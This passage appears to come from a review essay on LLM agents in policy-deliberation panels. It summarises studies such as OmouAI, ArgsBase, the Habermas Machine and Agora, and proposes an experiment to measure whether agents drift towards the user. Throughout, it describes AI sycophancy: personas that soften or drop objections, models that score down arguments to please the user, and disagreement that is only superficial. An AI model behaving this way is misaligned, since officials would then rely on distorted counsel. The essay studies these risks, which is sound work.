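| 18 | 0.73 | Humans |

A few agents helped the people agree among themselves. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, they hindered agreement because neither side fully adopted the other's way of speaking. With 18 agents, the group agreed strongly again, but in the agents' way of speaking. People in the group with three agents ended up with phrases about a sitting rabbit, while those in the group with 18 listed triangles and squares.

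The agents won partly because they all ran on one model and so started with similar descriptions. They also changed their wording less from round to round than people did. In groups with eight agents, telling the agents to adopt more of their partners' wording reduced their influence on the ideas in the final description. Telling them to stick to their own wording more than doubled that influence, but the group agreed less.

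The pattern needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact proportions. The statistics on movement are based on only one group of 24 at each proportion. A group's shared description can depend on chance meetings in the first few rounds, so a second group with the same mix might have settled on a different one. The 75% condition also included only six people.

The experiment shows that agents without a reason to defer can be harder to move than people, but it does not measure sycophancy. The agents did not know which partners were people, so they had no one in particular to please, and the game rewarded agreement for its own sake. An official with a panel of five agents makes up a sixth of the group, a smaller share than people had in any of these games. The agents may shift their stances towards hers while she adopts their vocabulary, speaking of "distributional effects" where she used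 to speak of shops closing. A test that tracks only the agents would miss the change in her vocabulary.

People's answers afterwards make this more worrying. They were generally less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took for an AI, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale after allowing for how similar the descriptions were. In the group with 18 agents, this reluctance reversed, yet people there agreed less with the group's final description than people in groups with few agents. They seem to have gone along with the agents because everybody else did, the same kind of conformity that earlier experiments found in models.

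Chen and colleagues recommend using few agents where the result should come from people, such as on deliberation platforms. They also suggest that a moderate share of agents could delay premature consensus. The second suggestion goes beyond what the game showed. The mixed groups disagreed because they could not settle on a common wording, and nobody in them was examining reasons.

### Sixteen students and two climate policies

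*Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, studied something closer to a policy debate. In groups of four, 16 master's students in the Netherlands discussed two contested proposals, one to require homeowners to improve the energy performance of their buildings and the other to expand wind power in the North Sea. Each group had one AI agent, running on DeepSeek-V4, and each student took part in two sessions, each with a different version of the agent.

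The researchers were interested in group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. One cause is that members shift towards what the group seems to approve of. The other is that they mostly hear arguments for the majority's view. If three of four members favour wind farms, for example, most of the arguments they hear will be for wind farms.

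The first version of the agent argued for views missing from the discussion, using personas that the researchers had built from a national survey of more than 12,000 people. After every two and a half minutes of chat, the program froze the conversation for half a minute, and the agent picked the persona whose view was most clearly missing. It explained who this person was and then argued their case with evidence from a prepared library. It kept a record of its arguments so that it would raise new ones in each of the five rounds. The second version summarised the discussion, pointed out common ground and suggested a compromise.

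Students filled in a survey before and after each session. The researchers counted a student as polarising if they moved in the direction the group had leaned on average at the start. Fewer students polarised with the first agent than with the second. The first agent mostly helped students hold their original positions and did not make them more likely to move against the group's leaning. Students also reported learning more and understanding other perspectives better, but the agent had little effect on how equal, respected or understood they felt.

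The second agent was agreeable even though it had no particular user to agree with. It looked for common ground, as a good facilitator does, and in a group that already leaned one way, the common ground lay on that side. Xia and colleagues conclude that the agent risked amplifying the leaning, but their design can't establish this because no group talked without an agent. Like-minded students might have become just as extreme on their own, in which case the second agent only failed to prevent it. Eight sessions with 16 students, all from one course, are also too few to measure the difference precisely.

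The useful part for an official's panel is that the agent's instructions required it to supply the argument the room lacked in every round, whatever the students said. It did not need to persuade anyone. An agent given only a shopkeeper's biography might stop objecting by round four. But the researchers surveyed the students and not the agent, so the study does not show whether the agent's arguments grew milder as the students argued back.

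### The experiment that seems to be missing

No published experiment seems to have tested the worry about drifting panels directly, by having a live person debate a policy with several agents and measuring how far the agents moved. The closest experiments each lack at least one of these elements.

| Study | Live person | Several agents | Policy question | Measures the agents' shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
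| Kasprova and colleagues | No, a line of text | Yes | No | Yes |
| *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Yes | No | One of 30 | Only which side its points favoured |
| Sun and Wang | Yes | No | Driverless cars | No, the researchers set them |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Xia and colleagues | Yes, four at a time | No | Yes | No |

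Such an experiment looks feasible, even though a live participant cannot sincerely argue both sides. The researcher can apply Conlon and Schwardmann's measure of polarisation to the agents instead of the people. She recruits some people who favour a road charge and some who oppose it, and gives them identical panels of agents. She asks each agent privately for its stance before the person speaks and again at the end. The agents' average final stance with supporters, minus their average with opponents, shows how far the panel follows the participant.

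Supporters and opponents would bring different arguments, so the researcher would also need to replay single turns, attributing the same message to the user in some runs and to another participant in others. She can't replay a whole debate this way, because the user's later messages respond to what the agents originally wrote.

Smaller effects take more people to detect. A common rule of thumb is to run about 16/d² debates on each side, where d is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.5 would take 64 supporters and 64 opponents. Detecting a difference of 0.2, about the size of the moderating effect in the 30 decisions, would take 400 of each. Five agents in one debate count as one observation here because they all hear the same person and one another.

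The experiment should also track the people's opinions and include a third group who decide without a panel. If the agents drift and the people still end up closer together than those who decided alone, the panel does some good despite its sycophancy, as the ordinary chatbot did. Asking people how sure they are before and after would detect cases where their confidence grows but their opinions don't change.

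## OmouAI and other designs meant to keep agents from giving way

Several research teams have built deliberation systems before anyone has run that experiment. Remedies such as ranking an agent's peers by sycophancy, hiding who said what, or rewriting the question (as CONSENSAGENT does) still let the agents reach a decision through discussion. Other designs restrict what an agent can do. OmouAI is the closest of these to the official's panel because one person uses it to debate a policy claim with several personas. Vasileiou and colleagues propose it as a way to reduce sycophancy.

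### A debate drawn as a graph

In OmouAI, the official first types a claim, such as "the city should charge drivers to enter the centre". She then picks the personas and the goals that matter to her, which might include some of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The claim and the goals become the starting points of a graph. Each later argument becomes a point with a strength between 0 and 1, and an arrow joins it to the argument it supports or attacks.

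A persona takes its turn by adding to this graph. The program gives the language model one argument, the arguments already attached to it, and a short specification of the persona's values, the evidence it accepts and how cautious it is. The model returns one new argument supporting or attacking the given one, or declines if the persona has nothing to add. Vasileiou and colleagues kept the specifications short because earlier studies found that irrelevant details make models worse at playing personas.

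A stakeholder's values affect both the arguments it makes and the scores it gives them. A domain expert may argue only from evidence. A devil's advocate may only attack, so the official cannot win it over.

Each argument is also classed as empirical ("most customers come by car"), predictive ("sales will fall") or normative ("small traders should not have to pay for cleaner air"). The model scores empirical and predictive arguments by the evidence the persona finds for them, and normative ones by how well they fit the persona's values. This addresses a weakness seen in the tests with labelled experts, where models gave an expert's answer about as much extra weight on moral questions as on factual ones.

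If one of the official's own messages takes a position, the model restates it as a single argument and proposes where it belongs in the graph. She can correct the placement. She also states her confidence on a five-level scale, which sets her argument's starting score.

### How the verdict comes out

A fixed formula then calculates how strongly the debate supports the claim. OmouAI offers several formulas, including DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) set out in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. Let b be an argument's starting score, s₁, s₂ and so on the strengths of its supporters, and a₁, a₂ and so on those of its attackers.

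- S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, or 0 if there are no supporters
- A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, or 0 if there are no attackers
- Strength = b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is at least as large as A
- Strength = b − b(A − S) if A is larger than S

An argument that nobody has supported or attacked keeps its starting score. The program starts with those arguments and works inwards to the claim, which has a neutral starting score of 0.5.

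Suppose the official supports the charge with an argument scored 0.9 and the shopkeeper persona attacks it with one scored 0.6. S − A is 0.3, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. If the official adds a second supporting argument scored 0.9, S becomes 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, and the claim's strength rises to about 0.70. All the scores are invented, and each later row of the table makes one change to the first exchange unless otherwise noted.

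| What happens | S | A | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official supports at 0.9, shopkeeper attacks at 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Official adds a second support at 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Official attacks the shopkeeper's argument at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Official does so, and the shopkeeper attacks her rebuttal at 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Delivery driver also attacks the claim at 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
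| Model scores the shopkeeper's argument at 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Shopkeeper persona declines to argue | 0.90 | 0 | 0.95 |

The official gains little by repeating herself, because S cannot exceed 1, and far more by attacking the objection. A second objector nearly cancels her argument, so the verdict also depends on how many personas she has invited from each side.

### What the formula cannot see

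DF-QuAD gives the same result for the same scores whoever is using it, so the formula itself cannot introduce a bias towards the official. But the language model writes the personas' arguments and scores them. If the shopkeeper's objection would have scored 0.6 and the model marks it down to 0.3 because the official favours the charge, the claim rises from 0.65 to 0.80, and the arithmetic is still correct. If the persona stops objecting altogether, the claim reaches 0.95, and the record would show only that the shopkeeper raised no objection.

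The design may reduce this risk because, as Vasileiou and colleagues describe it, the model works from one argument and its neighbours, so it faces less of the repeated pressure of a long chat with the official. But the claim contains her wording, and her own arguments may be among the neighbours. The paper reports no user study, so it does not show which effect is stronger.

A study by Freedman and colleagues gives some evidence of how well models score arguments. Models wrote one argument for and one against each of 1,500 claims (500 each on common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medicine), then scored both. When the model also gave the claim a starting score, DF-QuAD's verdicts were about as accurate as those from ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When the claim started at 0.5, as it does in OmouAI, DF-QuAD's verdicts were less accurate in all 22 combinations of model and question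 set, by 2 to 16 points.

With a neutral start, the verdict depends entirely on the arguments and their scores, so the models seem to have known more about the claims than their scored arguments conveyed. The models were small or are now old, and newer ones may do better. The result still matters for a policy debate, where nobody can check the verdicts against known answers.

The official can also steer the outcome without any flattery from the model. She can switch formulas during the debate, which may change the verdict on the same arguments, or ask a persona for an argument. Even the devil's advocate could help her, since attacking an objection strengthens the claim. If she got it to attack the shopkeeper's argument at 0.6, the objection would fall to 0.24 and the claim would rise to 0.83.

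### Contesting a verdict and insisting on one

Vasileiou and colleagues say that OmouAI's formulas guarantee "a user's intervention always moving the verdict in the direction the user intends". Freedman and colleagues proved a slightly weaker property for one of these formulas, DF-QuAD. Adding or strengthening an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's strength, but may leave it unchanged. For example, if one attack already has a strength of 1, further attacks have no effect. The quadratic energy model, another of the formulas, satisfies a stricter version of this property.

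The guarantee is useful when the user knows that the model has something wrong. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system rejected a true claim because of an attacking argument scored at 0.9. A user who spots the faulty reasoning can cut the score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true. Similarly, if the shopkeeper persona asserts that most customers drive, the official can attack that argument with her survey of the street. The verdict will move, and anyone reading the graph can see why. An ordinary chatbot comes with no guarantee that a correction will have any effect.

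But the formula does not check whether she has a survey. If she simply writes that the shopkeeper is wrong and chooses the top level of confidence, the claim rises just as much, because her argument's score reflects how sure she is. People are often surest of what they already believed, and an official who admits some doubt would have less influence than a stubborn one with the same evidence. OmouAI can therefore let a user win by insisting, which resistance to sycophancy is supposed to prevent.

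If the language model scored her arguments, this problem would go away but the risk of flattery would return. A colleague who opposes the charge could score them instead, or a model could do so in a separate session without knowing who wrote them. Either change would limit how far a bare assertion can move the verdict. The guarantee about direction would still hold, because it does not depend on the scores.

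The graph does make it easy to check how much the official's own arguments affect the verdict, because the formula is fixed and the program can delete them and recalculate. In the first exchange, the claim would fall from 0.65 to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20, so all of its apparent support comes from her own argument. She could see this before taking the verdict to a meeting. The recalculation would still miss objections that the personas had softened because of her, which only a counterfactual test would find.

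### A moderator between the user and the agents

*ArgsBase* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a system in which one person discusses a topic with two language models, Command R and Llama 3.3 70B. A third model moderates, and a fourth lists points of agreement and open questions beside the chat and draws a map of the arguments.

The moderator asks for clarification and uses partial agreements to move the discussion forward, as its prompt instructs, but its role is not to defend dissent. The prompts for the two debating models ask them to be open to revising their views, and one suggests thanking the other participants. Neither prompt gives its model a viewpoint to defend. Since the person proposes the topic and the program brings her back at least once every three turns, she can keep repeating her opinion to agents that have been told to be accommodating.

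Turkstra and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, who chose their own topics. All agreed that it helped them consider several perspectives, but one remarked that the agents sometimes seemed overly aligned with the user's views. Turkstra and colleagues also list as a limitation that the models may produce answers that please the user, or disagree only superficially, giving the appearance of opposition.

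One remark is not enough to show how often this happens. The other 11 participants' satisfaction is not very reassuring either, since most of the novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* failed to notice sycophancy. Still, the complaint is about this exact problem and came from a person who had just debated with several agents. Superficial disagreement may be harder to correct, because a developer who sees an agent object in every round could easily conclude that it is independent.

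### Devil's advocates in groups of people

A devil's advocate should help most when everyone has agreed too soon. Researchers have tried using a language model as the devil's advocate in human groups. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person saw some facts that everyone had and some that nobody else had. Each person's facts alone pointed to the wrong candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by sharing what its members knew.

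Some groups had a GPT-5 facilitator. After each message, it scored from 0 to 100 how much the group would gain from a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or an objection to an emerging consensus. If the highest score exceeded 70, the facilitator sent that kind of message. It had no access to any of the candidates' ratings. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) when the facilitator wrote to the whole group and the same number when it wrote to each member privately.

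This is good evidence for the facilitator as a whole, but it doesn't show that the devil's advocate helped. Nearly everyone received a summary, and most also received an objection, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The facilitated groups also had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, whereas objections that made groups hesitate would have made unanimous votes less common. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, part of the gain may come from members who knew the answer getting the others to vote with them.

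The timing rule would suit an official's panel. A program could watch for agents that agree quickly after the official speaks and call for an objection then, instead of requiring one agent to object throughout. The facilitator's ignorance also helped, since it had no position to abandon. But the hiring task had a right answer that private facts revealed. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether such a facilitator helps when no fact is decisive, as with the fairness of a road charge.

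An AI devil's advocate may also help people who disagree with someone senior. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said it had made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another junior member doubted that the tool was worth the effort if the decision came out the same. The paper hypothesizes that moderate challenge improves both decisions and satisfaction, while too much overloads the group and makes people stop using the tool.

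*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes two versions of this support. In one, a GPT-4o agent writes its own rebuttals to the majority. In the other, the dissenting member can also privately send the agent counterarguments, which it presents as its own. The plumber in the road-charge debate might use the second version to raise an objection that the agents would otherwise discount because of who he is. The system also compares the meanings of sentences to catch repetition, and OmouAI could use a similar check to stop a reworded argument from counting twice.

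### A mediator that takes no side

The Habermas Machine has no agents that take sides, so it avoids the problem of agents changing sides. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained it to write a statement that a group of people with different opinions would endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

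Typically, five people each privately write a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second, the reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the program combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The participants then rank the best drafts themselves, write private criticisms of the winner, and choose among revised versions.

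This training resembles the process that can make an assistant sycophantic, because both teach a model to produce text that people approve of. If the official were the only participant, the best-scoring statement would be the one she most wanted to sign, but in a group of five, a statement that flatters one person loses votes from the others. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, reports that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement.

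Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for good statements, not professionals. Tessler and colleagues also measured group agreement, the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after mediation, equivalent to one group in five moving from a three-to-two split (a score of 20) to a four-to-one split (a score of 60). It did not change when participants only read and rated one another's opinions.

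That movement was not necessarily warranted, because the system does no fact-checking and an ill-informed group may get an ill-informed statement. Opinions also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the statements did reflect dissent. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the version written after criticisms.

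A developer could use the criticism stage in an official's panel by privately asking each agent what the summary of the debate leaves out. Using the whole method would be less sensible, because if the shopkeeper and the economist had already moved towards the official's view, the election would count the opinions they had taken from her as votes. The statement would look like a compromise among six parties but would largely be a compromise with her.

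The essay adds that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups may produce short, bland statements with little substance. A statement that everybody can accept may leave out the objection that an official testing a policy most needs to hear.

### Recorded voices that cannot be talked round

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) keeps the objections in the words of the people who made them. An AI interviewer recorded 90 Americans talking about the minimum wage and about whether firms should favour domestic applicants. A user then writes a policy, and a language model reads each transcript and predicts, from 0 to 100, how strongly that person would support it. The screen shows the 90 people along a line by predicted support. Clicking on a person plays about a minute of their recording, which the model has selected to explain the predicted position.

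When the user revises the policy, the people on the screen move, but they never reply to her, so her arguments cannot change what they say. A plumber in such a collection would keep describing his own costs however often she praised the charge. Any drift would have to come from the model's predictions and its choice of clips.

Ravi and colleagues checked the predictions against how the interviewees had voted on two policies, and found them 82% accurate. But the interviews covered the same topics, so many people had probably told the interviewer more or less how they would vote. Each time a user revises a draft, the tool has the harder task of predicting how people would react to a new compromise. A model that tends to overestimate approval would make each revision look more popular than it is.

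In the experiment with users, about half of the 44 students had the full tool, and the rest saw only how support was spread, without profiles or voices. Students with the full tool rated their understanding of other people's views at 5.60 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.72 for the others. Their policies also acknowledged opposing views more, scoring 0.59 out of 1 against 0.31. The improvement in overall quality was smaller and just short of statistical significance.

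Predicted support in both groups rose from near 50% to about the same level, 70% to 75%. Some students without the voices raised it by making their policies vaguer, and one described "trying to convolute the statement". Ravi and colleagues conclude that their score rewards popularity, which is not the same as quality. Any panel that outputs a level of support could have the same problem, because the official can raise the number by removing whatever anyone might object to, even if no agent defers to her.

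A direct check would be to take the students' final drafts back to the 90 interviewees and ask them to vote.
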